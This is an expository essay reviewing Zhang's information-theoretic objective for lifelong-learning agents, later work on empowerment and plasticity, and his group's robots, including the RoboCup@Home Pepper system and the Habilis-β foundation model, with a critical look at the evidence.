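The three buttons show how D produces exploration. If the agent presses them evenly, D is 1.26 bits for A and B but only 0.42 for C, so it should press C less. If it almost never presses C, lamps 3 and 4 become so rare that C's divergence exceeds the others, and it should press C more. The three divergences are equal, at 1.09 bits, when the agent presses C 2 times in 17.

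Still and Precup compare λ to a temperature. When λ is very high, the agent ignores the state when it chooses an action. As λ approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the largest D + αQ, and it still explores because D is part of the sum. They describe α as how hungry the agent is, and suggest that a robot could set it from its battery charge. Dropping D gives the earlier case of the robot with the cup and the plate, with β = α/λ.

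The combined objective does little to settle the trade-offs that Zhang started from. Still and Precup assumed that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it doesn't need a summary of the past, and the penalty on memory drops out. The formula also doesn't measure how hard it is to revise a model or transfer it to a new task.

Only the reward term covers more than the next step. Still and Precup's example without rewards shows why this matters. It has two states, one where the actions "stay" and "flip" always work and one where the next state is a coin toss whatever the agent does. An agent that maximizes predictive power one step at a time chooses "stay" in the reliable state with probability 1/2, and averages 0.5 bits per step in the long run. If it chose "stay" with probability 3/4, it would spend two thirds of its time in that state and average 0.58 bits. (The paper's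 appendix gives this second average as about 5/4 bits, which is impossible with only two states.) Still and Precup say that the agent eventually finds the 3/4 policy, but their formula treats the current mix of states as fixed and always yields 1/2.

### Objections to seeking information

Maximizing information can conflict with maximizing reward. *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas, 2018) models a creature that hunts for food on a ring. At each step the food stays put or moves one place left or right, and the creature can jump anywhere. After each jump it learns its distance from the food, but not the direction.

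A creature that knows where the food was a moment ago learns more by jumping next to that spot than by jumping to it. From the neighboring spot, the distance to the food (0, 1 or 2) is enough to locate it exactly, while from the original spot, a distance of 1 doesn't show which side the food is on. The creature that maximizes information therefore always avoids the spot where the food is most likely to be. When the food moves each way with probability 0.26, this creature lands on the food 26% of the time. A hybrid that goes straight for the food when it knows where the food was, and otherwise gathers information, lands on it 36% of the time.

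The value term partly answers this objection, since an agent with a large enough α will go for the food. But no single balance between information and reward will suit every environment, because Agarwala and colleagues found that the best strategy for getting food depends on how predictably the food moves. The hybrid strategy was best when the food was most predictable, always choosing the most likely spot was best when it was moderately predictable, and maximizing information was best when it was most erratic.

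The best argument for the information term is that a lifelong learner doesn't know what its rewards will be for the rest of its life. For an agent that did know and planned perfectly, the term would be redundant, because the agent would already gather information exactly when that increased its reward. Little and Sommer's *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) gives the term some support. In their experiments, simulated agents in mazes and other small worlds chose actions by how much they expected to learn. These agents learned faster than agents using earlier methods, and did better afterwards at navigating and collecting rewards.

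Little and Sommer's agents instead maximized the expected improvement in their models, which falls to zero once an agent knows its world. Predictive power doesn't fall at that point, so an agent maximizing it would go on pressing C twice in every 17 presses for as long as it ran, even if it understood the three buttons completely. What Zhang calls curiosity is closer to a preference for varied and predictable effects, regardless of how much the agent already knows.

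*Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward* (2013) came closest to a direct test of the combination, examining agents that maximized a reward plus predictive information. According to *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016), the added term helped at first but led to weaker results in the long run. This suggests that α should grow as the agent learns. It doesn't refute the full formula, because predictive information leaves out the action and the test had no information cost.

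Zhang does not set values for α or λ. Without them, the formula can rank two policies only if one is at least as good as the other on all three terms, which will be rare. Still and Precup suggest ways to set λ, such as basing it on the robot's memory or lowering it as the robot learns more. They left testing in large environments to future work.

Even once the weights are set, the agent has to estimate mutual information from its sensor data, which is hard when the data are detailed. A camera almost never records the same image twice. If a robot has 1,000 pairs of successive images and all the images are different, each one seems to identify its successor perfectly. Simple counting then gives log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, of predictive information, even if the images are random noise. To counter this bias, Still proposes a correction and a limit on how much detail the model may hold for a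 given amount of data.

### Empowerment and continual learning since 2025

Researchers have recently returned to these measures for continual learning, another name for lifelong learning. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions, the reverse of empowerment. They prove that the sum of the two over any given interval can't exceed a fixed limit, so an agent can't maximize both at once.

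Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a switch. In the room at one end, the switch does nothing and the lamp changes at random, so the mouse has much to react to but no control. In the room at the other end, the switch fully controls the lamp. The mouse can move between rooms, and Abel and colleagues suggest that agents could likewise alternate between phases of high plasticity and high empowerment.

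Plasticity is closely related to the information cost I(S;A) in Zhang's formula, since both measure how much an agent's actions depend on what it senses. Zhang's formula penalizes this dependence, while Abel and colleagues treat it as a capacity that every agent needs. If λ is too high, the agent lowers its information cost by ceasing to respond to the world, which is a flaw in a lifelong learner.

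An agent shouldn't maximize plasticity alone either. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how to maximize it in small simulated worlds. When their agent could choose between a room where its moves worked and one where every move sent it to a random square, it headed for the random room. In a simpler world, it ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Plasticity in this sense also differs from learning, since a thermostat responds to what it senses but never learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the agent's parameters change.

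*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proposes an objective called interactivity, under which any agent that stops learning is suboptimal.

Other researchers have returned to what the agent's model should contain, a question that the combined objective dropped. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that if somebody else defines the states, an agent that maximizes empowerment may become specialized to those definitions. It proposes measuring empowerment over the agent's own internal representations instead. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), Dai, Gopnik and colleagues developed this into a score for possible changes to a model. The score is high when the changes available to the agent reliably lead to many different future models.

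Dai and colleagues tested the idea on 70 people who played an alchemy game. At each step, players chose how finely to observe some flasks and which flask to alter. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. Players chose the medium setting most often, on 43% of decisions, and those who used it more tended to achieve more goals. The new score best predicted how finely people chose to observe, and ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they altered. The human data are only correlational, but the researchers also built the score into simulated agents, where it helped the agents transfer what they had learned between tasks more than exploration did.

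## What Zhang's group built, and how much of the theory it uses

An engineer could use two parts of Zhang's 2013 paper, the perception-action cycle and the objective functions. The cycle is easy to find in his group's robots, but the objective functions are not.

### A humanoid, a memory game and some cartoons

*Online Learning of Uneven Terrain for Humanoid Bipedal Walking* (Yi, Zhang and Lee, 2010) is one of the clearest examples of the loop, though it is older than the paper. It describes a small humanoid robot that walks on ground of unknown slope. The robot's ankles yield a little under load, so it can use them to probe the surface. It combines readings from its joints and inertial sensors to estimate the overall slope and any local disturbances, then adjusts its gait as it walks. In tests in a physically realistic simulation and on a commercially available robot, it adapted fast enough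 to keep walking stably as the surface changed.

This robot gets its data by acting, as Zhang recommends. But it probes the ground because its designers programmed it to, not because it calculated that probing would be informative. The method estimates a slope and keeps the robot upright, but it doesn't maximize any measure of information.

In 2009 Zhang wrote about teaching an agent through a "multimodal memory game", in which the agent handles more than one kind of input, such as pictures and words. In his 2017 report to the US Air Force, he recalled predicting in that paper that learning to solve real problems needs far more memory than people had thought. He took the success of very large neural networks as evidence for this. The prediction is in some tension with the 2013 paper, whose information bottleneck penalizes the learner for every bit it keeps about the past. The two are compatible,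 since a huge network can still keep few bits about any one input, but the formula doesn't penalize the size of the network, which accounts for much of the memory a real machine needs.

The group's own model of memory was the hypernetwork. Zhang (2008) proposed it in *Hypernetworks* as a model for human-like learning, and named continuity as one of the three most fundamental principles of such learning. A hypernetwork can link any number of items at once, whereas an ordinary network links them in pairs. A household robot with this kind of memory could have a single link joining "blue", "cup", "counter" and "morning", and strengthen it whenever all four occurred together. If the family started putting cups straight into the dishwasher, the robot could weaken that link and add another. This would change the structure of its memory, which Zhang thinks is necessary for a lifelong learner.

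Zhang's project on "Bio-Inspired Human-Level Machine Learning" combined this model with DNA computing, in which strands of DNA in a test tube carry out the calculations. SNU Biointelligence Lab's *Molecular ML* lists the tasks the researchers tried, including parsing and generating sentences, learning concepts from cartoon videos, and solving anagrams. In related work, Lee, Lee and colleagues learned a language model from a collection of dramas and used it to identify the style of an unknown drama (*A molecular evolutionary algorithm for learning hypernetworks on simulated DNA computers*, 2011).

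The SNU Biointelligence Lab lists the 2013 paper among this project's publications, along with a 2012 workshop paper by Zhang on predictive information in an endless stream of episodes. The theory and the hypernetworks therefore developed side by side. But the lab's description of the learning model concerns weighted links and learning from few examples, not predictive information. Actions also played little part in the learning, since a viewer's conclusions don't change what happens in a cartoon. In Zhang's taxonomy, a learner that watches cartoons is a passive observer. The lab wanted more than this and describes its goal as hypernetworks that organize themselves through the perception-action cycle.

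### Merging networks to prevent forgetting

The 2013 paper has no mechanism against catastrophic forgetting, but the group later worked on several. In 2016 the group published a design with two separate memories. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried a simpler method in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting by Incremental Moment Matching* (2017). They trained a network on one task, trained a copy of it on the next, and merged the two by averaging their weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what a network has learned.

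In the basic version, a weight that is 2 after the first task and 4 after the second becomes 3. A more careful version also estimates how precisely each task determines the weight. If the first task determines it nine times as precisely, the merged weight is (9 × 2 + 1 × 4)/10 = 2.2. This is close to the first task's value, and moving the weight away from 4 does little harm to performance on the second task.

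Averaging the weights of two networks normally produces one that performs badly, because networks trained separately can store the same skill in different places. Starting the second network from the first one's weights avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained three networks in succession, each on 6,000 different images, and found that the average of the three did better than any one of them. When the second network didn't start from the first, the weight settings between the two included ones that performed badly.

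They then trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in two batches, first 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9. With default settings, ordinary training was 48% accurate on all ten digits, about what you would expect if the network had forgotten the first batch. The best version of moment matching reached 94%. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method that discourages changes to weights important to earlier tasks, reached 53%.

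That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. A cruder penalty, which discourages changes to all weights equally, reached 86% on the same test. In another experiment, where the researchers shuffled the pixels differently for each task, moment matching and elastic weight consolidation were nearly tied at about 98%.

The basic average in moment matching minimizes a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, an information-theoretic measure that Still and Precup used to compare the results of an agent's actions. But Lee and colleagues used it to compare probability distributions over a network's weights, so it has no direct connection with how well an agent predicts or controls its surroundings. Their network doesn't act, and someone else decides when each task begins. Its structure also stays the same, so by Zhang's 2013 standard it is only tuning its parameters.

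Other researchers have since worked on these limitations. Lee and colleagues had assumed that uncertainty about one weight is unrelated to uncertainty about any other, and *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) relaxed a similar assumption. NC State (2026) announced CHEEM, a method that can change a network's structure. For a new task, it can reuse, adapt or skip parts of the network, or add new ones. Nobody has solved the general problem, and in *Dynamic Nested Hierarchies*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) argue that today's models, including large language models, still adapt poorly to changing environments because their architectures are too rigid.

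### A Pepper robot in Nagoya

The group built its fullest version of the loop in 2017, on a social robot called Pepper that SoftBank makes. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Perception-Action-Learning System for Mobile Social-Service Robots using Deep Learning*, divided its software into 18 modules:

- Ten perception modules do things like detecting objects, estimating people's poses, recognizing individuals and turning speech into commands.
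- Five action modules let the robot navigate, approach things, follow or guide a person, and back away from obstacles.
- Three learning modules save pictures of people, the positions of people and objects on a map, and descriptions of what each person is like.

The modules run on a separate computer that communicates with the robot over Wi-Fi, and one cycle takes about 0.2 seconds. (Speech recognition alone takes about a second, so the robot can't be waiting for it on every cycle.)

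In a laboratory test, a person told the robot to find James in the kitchen and guide him to the entrance. For a command like this, the system combines the spoken words with its stored information about people and places. The robot drives to the kitchen, looks for people, and compares them with its saved pictures. While guiding James, it periodically checks that he is still there. The robot carried out this command and two others correctly.

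The saved pictures and positions match Zhang's memory state, m, fairly well. But the robot learns only by saving new entries. Its most important perception modules use neural networks that other researchers designed, and none of the 18 modules retrains them while the robot works. The robot carries out commands and has no general quantity to maximize. Lee and colleagues credit the cycle to a 2008 article by the neuroscientist David Badre. They don't cite the 2013 paper, and neither does Zhang in the Air Force report.

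Zhang's team, AUPAIR, entered the robot in RoboCup@Home, a contest for household robots, held that year in Nagoya. In its division, the Social Standard Platform League, AUPAIR came first of seven teams and had the highest score in every test. Zhang gives the scores, shown here beside those of the runner-up:

| Test | AUPAIR | UTS Unleashed |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 45.00 | 33.33 |
| Speech and person recognition | 117.50 | 85.50 |
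| Cocktail party | 30.00 | 27.50 |
| Help me carry | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| General-purpose commands | 42.50 | 17.50 |
| **Total after the first tests** | **245.00** | **163.83** |
| Open challenge | 178.47 | 121.53 |
| Tour guide | 95.00 | 0.00 |
| Restaurant | 40.00 | 0.00 |
| Second general-purpose test | 70.00 | 0.00 |
| **Total after the second tests** | **628.47** | **285.36** |

More than half of the final margin came from the last three tests, in which the runner-up scored nothing. In the first general-purpose test, AUPAIR's robot had to tell Jacob the time at the kitchen table, find a hairspray and count the cokes on a desk, and it did all three.

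This is good evidence that the system worked and outperformed its rivals. Every team used the same model of robot, so better hardware doesn't explain the result. But the teams wrote different software, and AUPAIR could have won because of its object detector, its speech processing or more careful preparation. The other robots also had to sense and act. To isolate the effect of the loop, the team would have needed to run the same tests with the same modules and cut one connection at a time, for instance by erasing the robot's record of where things were.

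Zhang says the robot needed perception, action and learning. He bases this on his experience developing it and gives no scores for the robot with one of these removed.

### Following a person around a corner

The same project also tested a narrower ability under more controlled conditions. Zhang describes a system that lets a home robot follow a person and find them again if it loses sight of them. It detects and identifies the person in about 0.3 seconds and records their position as they walk. In one trial, the robot stayed within 2.5 metres of a person who changed speed, moved from side to side and walked straight past it. It also avoided obstacles the researchers put in its way.

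If the robot loses the person, it fits a curve to their recorded positions and heads for where the curve predicts they will be. The team compared three ways to predict the position. The first assumes that the person keeps their momentum. The second, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that best fits the recorded positions. The third, Bayesian regression, combines the positions with a prior, which can prevent wild extrapolations from a few noisy measurements.

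In the easier case, the person went through a door and turned right, and the robot could still glimpse them through the doorway. It found them with all three methods, but much faster with the Bayesian one. In the hard case, the person turned left and hid behind a wall. The robot never got out of the doorway with the momentum method, and with maximum likelihood it drove too far to recognize the person. With the Bayesian method, it found them in about 3 seconds on average. The averages come from 100 trials.

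These tests are better evidence than the contest of what caused the success, because the team changed the prediction method and kept the task the same. They support the 2013 paper's use of Bayesian prediction, but not its objectives for action. The robot goes where it expects the person to be, rather than to the spot where it would learn the most about where they went. It resembles the creature in Agarwala and colleagues' foraging model that jumps straight to the most likely location of the food.

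The project's stated aim was to develop algorithms for robots that "actively collect data", and its publications include a short Korean paper on active image learning by household robots. The contest robot collected data as it moved, but only while carrying out its commands.

### Habilis learns from demonstrations

Zhang now works on what he calls physical AI. In June 2026 he described it to 진 as AI that has entered the physical world, with a body that perceives reality through sensors and actuators. His main example is robots, but he also includes self-driving cars. He counts temperature, humidity and camera readings from factories as physical data.

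Zhang leads Tommoro Robotics, a company that grew out of his lab and sells robot foundation models, which are large networks that engineers can adapt to different robots and tasks. *Habilis-β* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these models. Zhang advised on the work, as did Seung-Joon Yi, who worked on the walking humanoid.

Habilis-β takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, and produces a short series of movements. It is trained in three stages. First it learns to imitate "play" data, which the team records while people operate a robot by remote control with no particular task. Then it learns to imitate about ten hours of people performing the target task repeatedly without a break. Finally, the team trains a faster version of the model that computes its movements in two steps instead of at least ten.

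The main training objective measures how badly the model imitates. For a single movement, say that the human operator moved the gripper by a = 0.3, and that the computer draws a random number ε = 1.1. It mixes the two in some proportion τ:

x = τε + (1 − τ)a.

At τ = 0.5, x is 0.7. The model takes x, τ, the camera images and the instruction as input and must predict ε − a, which is 0.8. Training reduces the average squared error of these predictions. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and subtracts the model's prediction. If the prediction is right, 1.1 − 0.8 recovers the human's movement of 0.3.

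This objective does not include predictive power, reward or information cost. Its closest counterpart in the 2013 paper is prediction error, but Zhang's passive observer predicts the next state of the world, while Habilis-β predicts what a person would do.

The team tested the model on a humanoid that had to pick one object from each of two crowded bins and drop both into a box moving along a conveyor. They compared the model with π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. They ran each model for an hour and counted how often a person had to step in.

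| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Seconds between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Standard | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and repeated tasks | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Standard | 33 | 53.7 | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and repeated tasks | 63 | 78.2 | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and repeated tasks, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |

Habilis-β clearly did best, though a person still had to intervene about 26 times in the hour. The company ran the comparison itself, and Physical Intelligence, which made one of the rival models, released a newer one, π0.7, in April 2026. ForkLog reported that π0.7 can combine learned skills to do new tasks, and that it folded T-shirts with a type of robot for which it had no training data on that task.

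The loop does influence how Kang and colleagues collect their data. Robot demonstrations usually stop at the first success, and someone then resets the scene. A working robot has to start each task in the state the last one left, and in early experiments the team found that models trained the usual way got worse quickly when they had to repeat a task. Demonstrations that stop at the first success don't show the model how its own actions will change what it sees next, which was also Zhang's objection to fixed datasets in 2013. The team therefore records people who carry on without resetting.

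But Habilis-β doesn't explore. The curiosity in its play data is that of the human operator, who decides what to grasp, push and drop. Once training ends, the robot senses and acts many times a minute without learning from the results. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their training is static, and they leave continual learning, the subject of Zhang's paper 13 years earlier, to future work.

It makes sense to start with demonstrations because a humanoid that learned by trying out movements could break things or hurt somebody, and would waste a lot of time before it packed its first box. But people then have to supply the experience. If the robot keeps dropping a kind of bottle that no operator handled, somebody has to notice and record more demonstrations, whereas the agent in the 2013 paper is supposed to choose for itself what to try next.

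### Zhang's case for action data

In a talk on September 7, 2026, Zhang said that physical AI is limited more by a lack of good action data than by its models. According to *장병탁 교수 "피지컬 AI는 이제 시작…데이터 팩토리 더 투자해야"* (박, 2026), he said that South Korea had fallen 30 years behind in large language models and in collecting text and images, but that physical AI was only beginning. He wants the country to use its strength in manufacturing and invest more in "data factories", which collect data from industrial sites.

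His own company's results partly support him. Good data seems to help a great deal once the model is good enough to use it. On the conveyor task, better data raised π0.5 from 19 tasks an hour to 79 with no change of model. Replacing π0.5 with Habilis-β raised the figure to 124, a smaller gain, and some of it may also come from data, since the team had sped up the demonstrations for Habilis-β. In simulation, though, the choice of model made a very large difference. With the same play and repeated-task data, π0.5 completed 207 tasks an hour and GR00T N1.5 completed 5.

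Others in the industry agree about the shortage. At the same event, 김민표 (Kim Min-pyo), the head of Doosan Robotics, argued that robot companies have to make their own data, while language models could draw on the internet. His company sells robots, so he isn't neutral either.

Zhang has a more direct interest. He chairs the K-Humanoid Alliance, a government-backed group that includes his company, Tommoro Robotics, and he told 진 that the state should fund physical AI more generously. Tommoro develops Habilis Console, a platform for collecting robot demonstrations and training models on them. This product could benefit if the government spends more on data factories.
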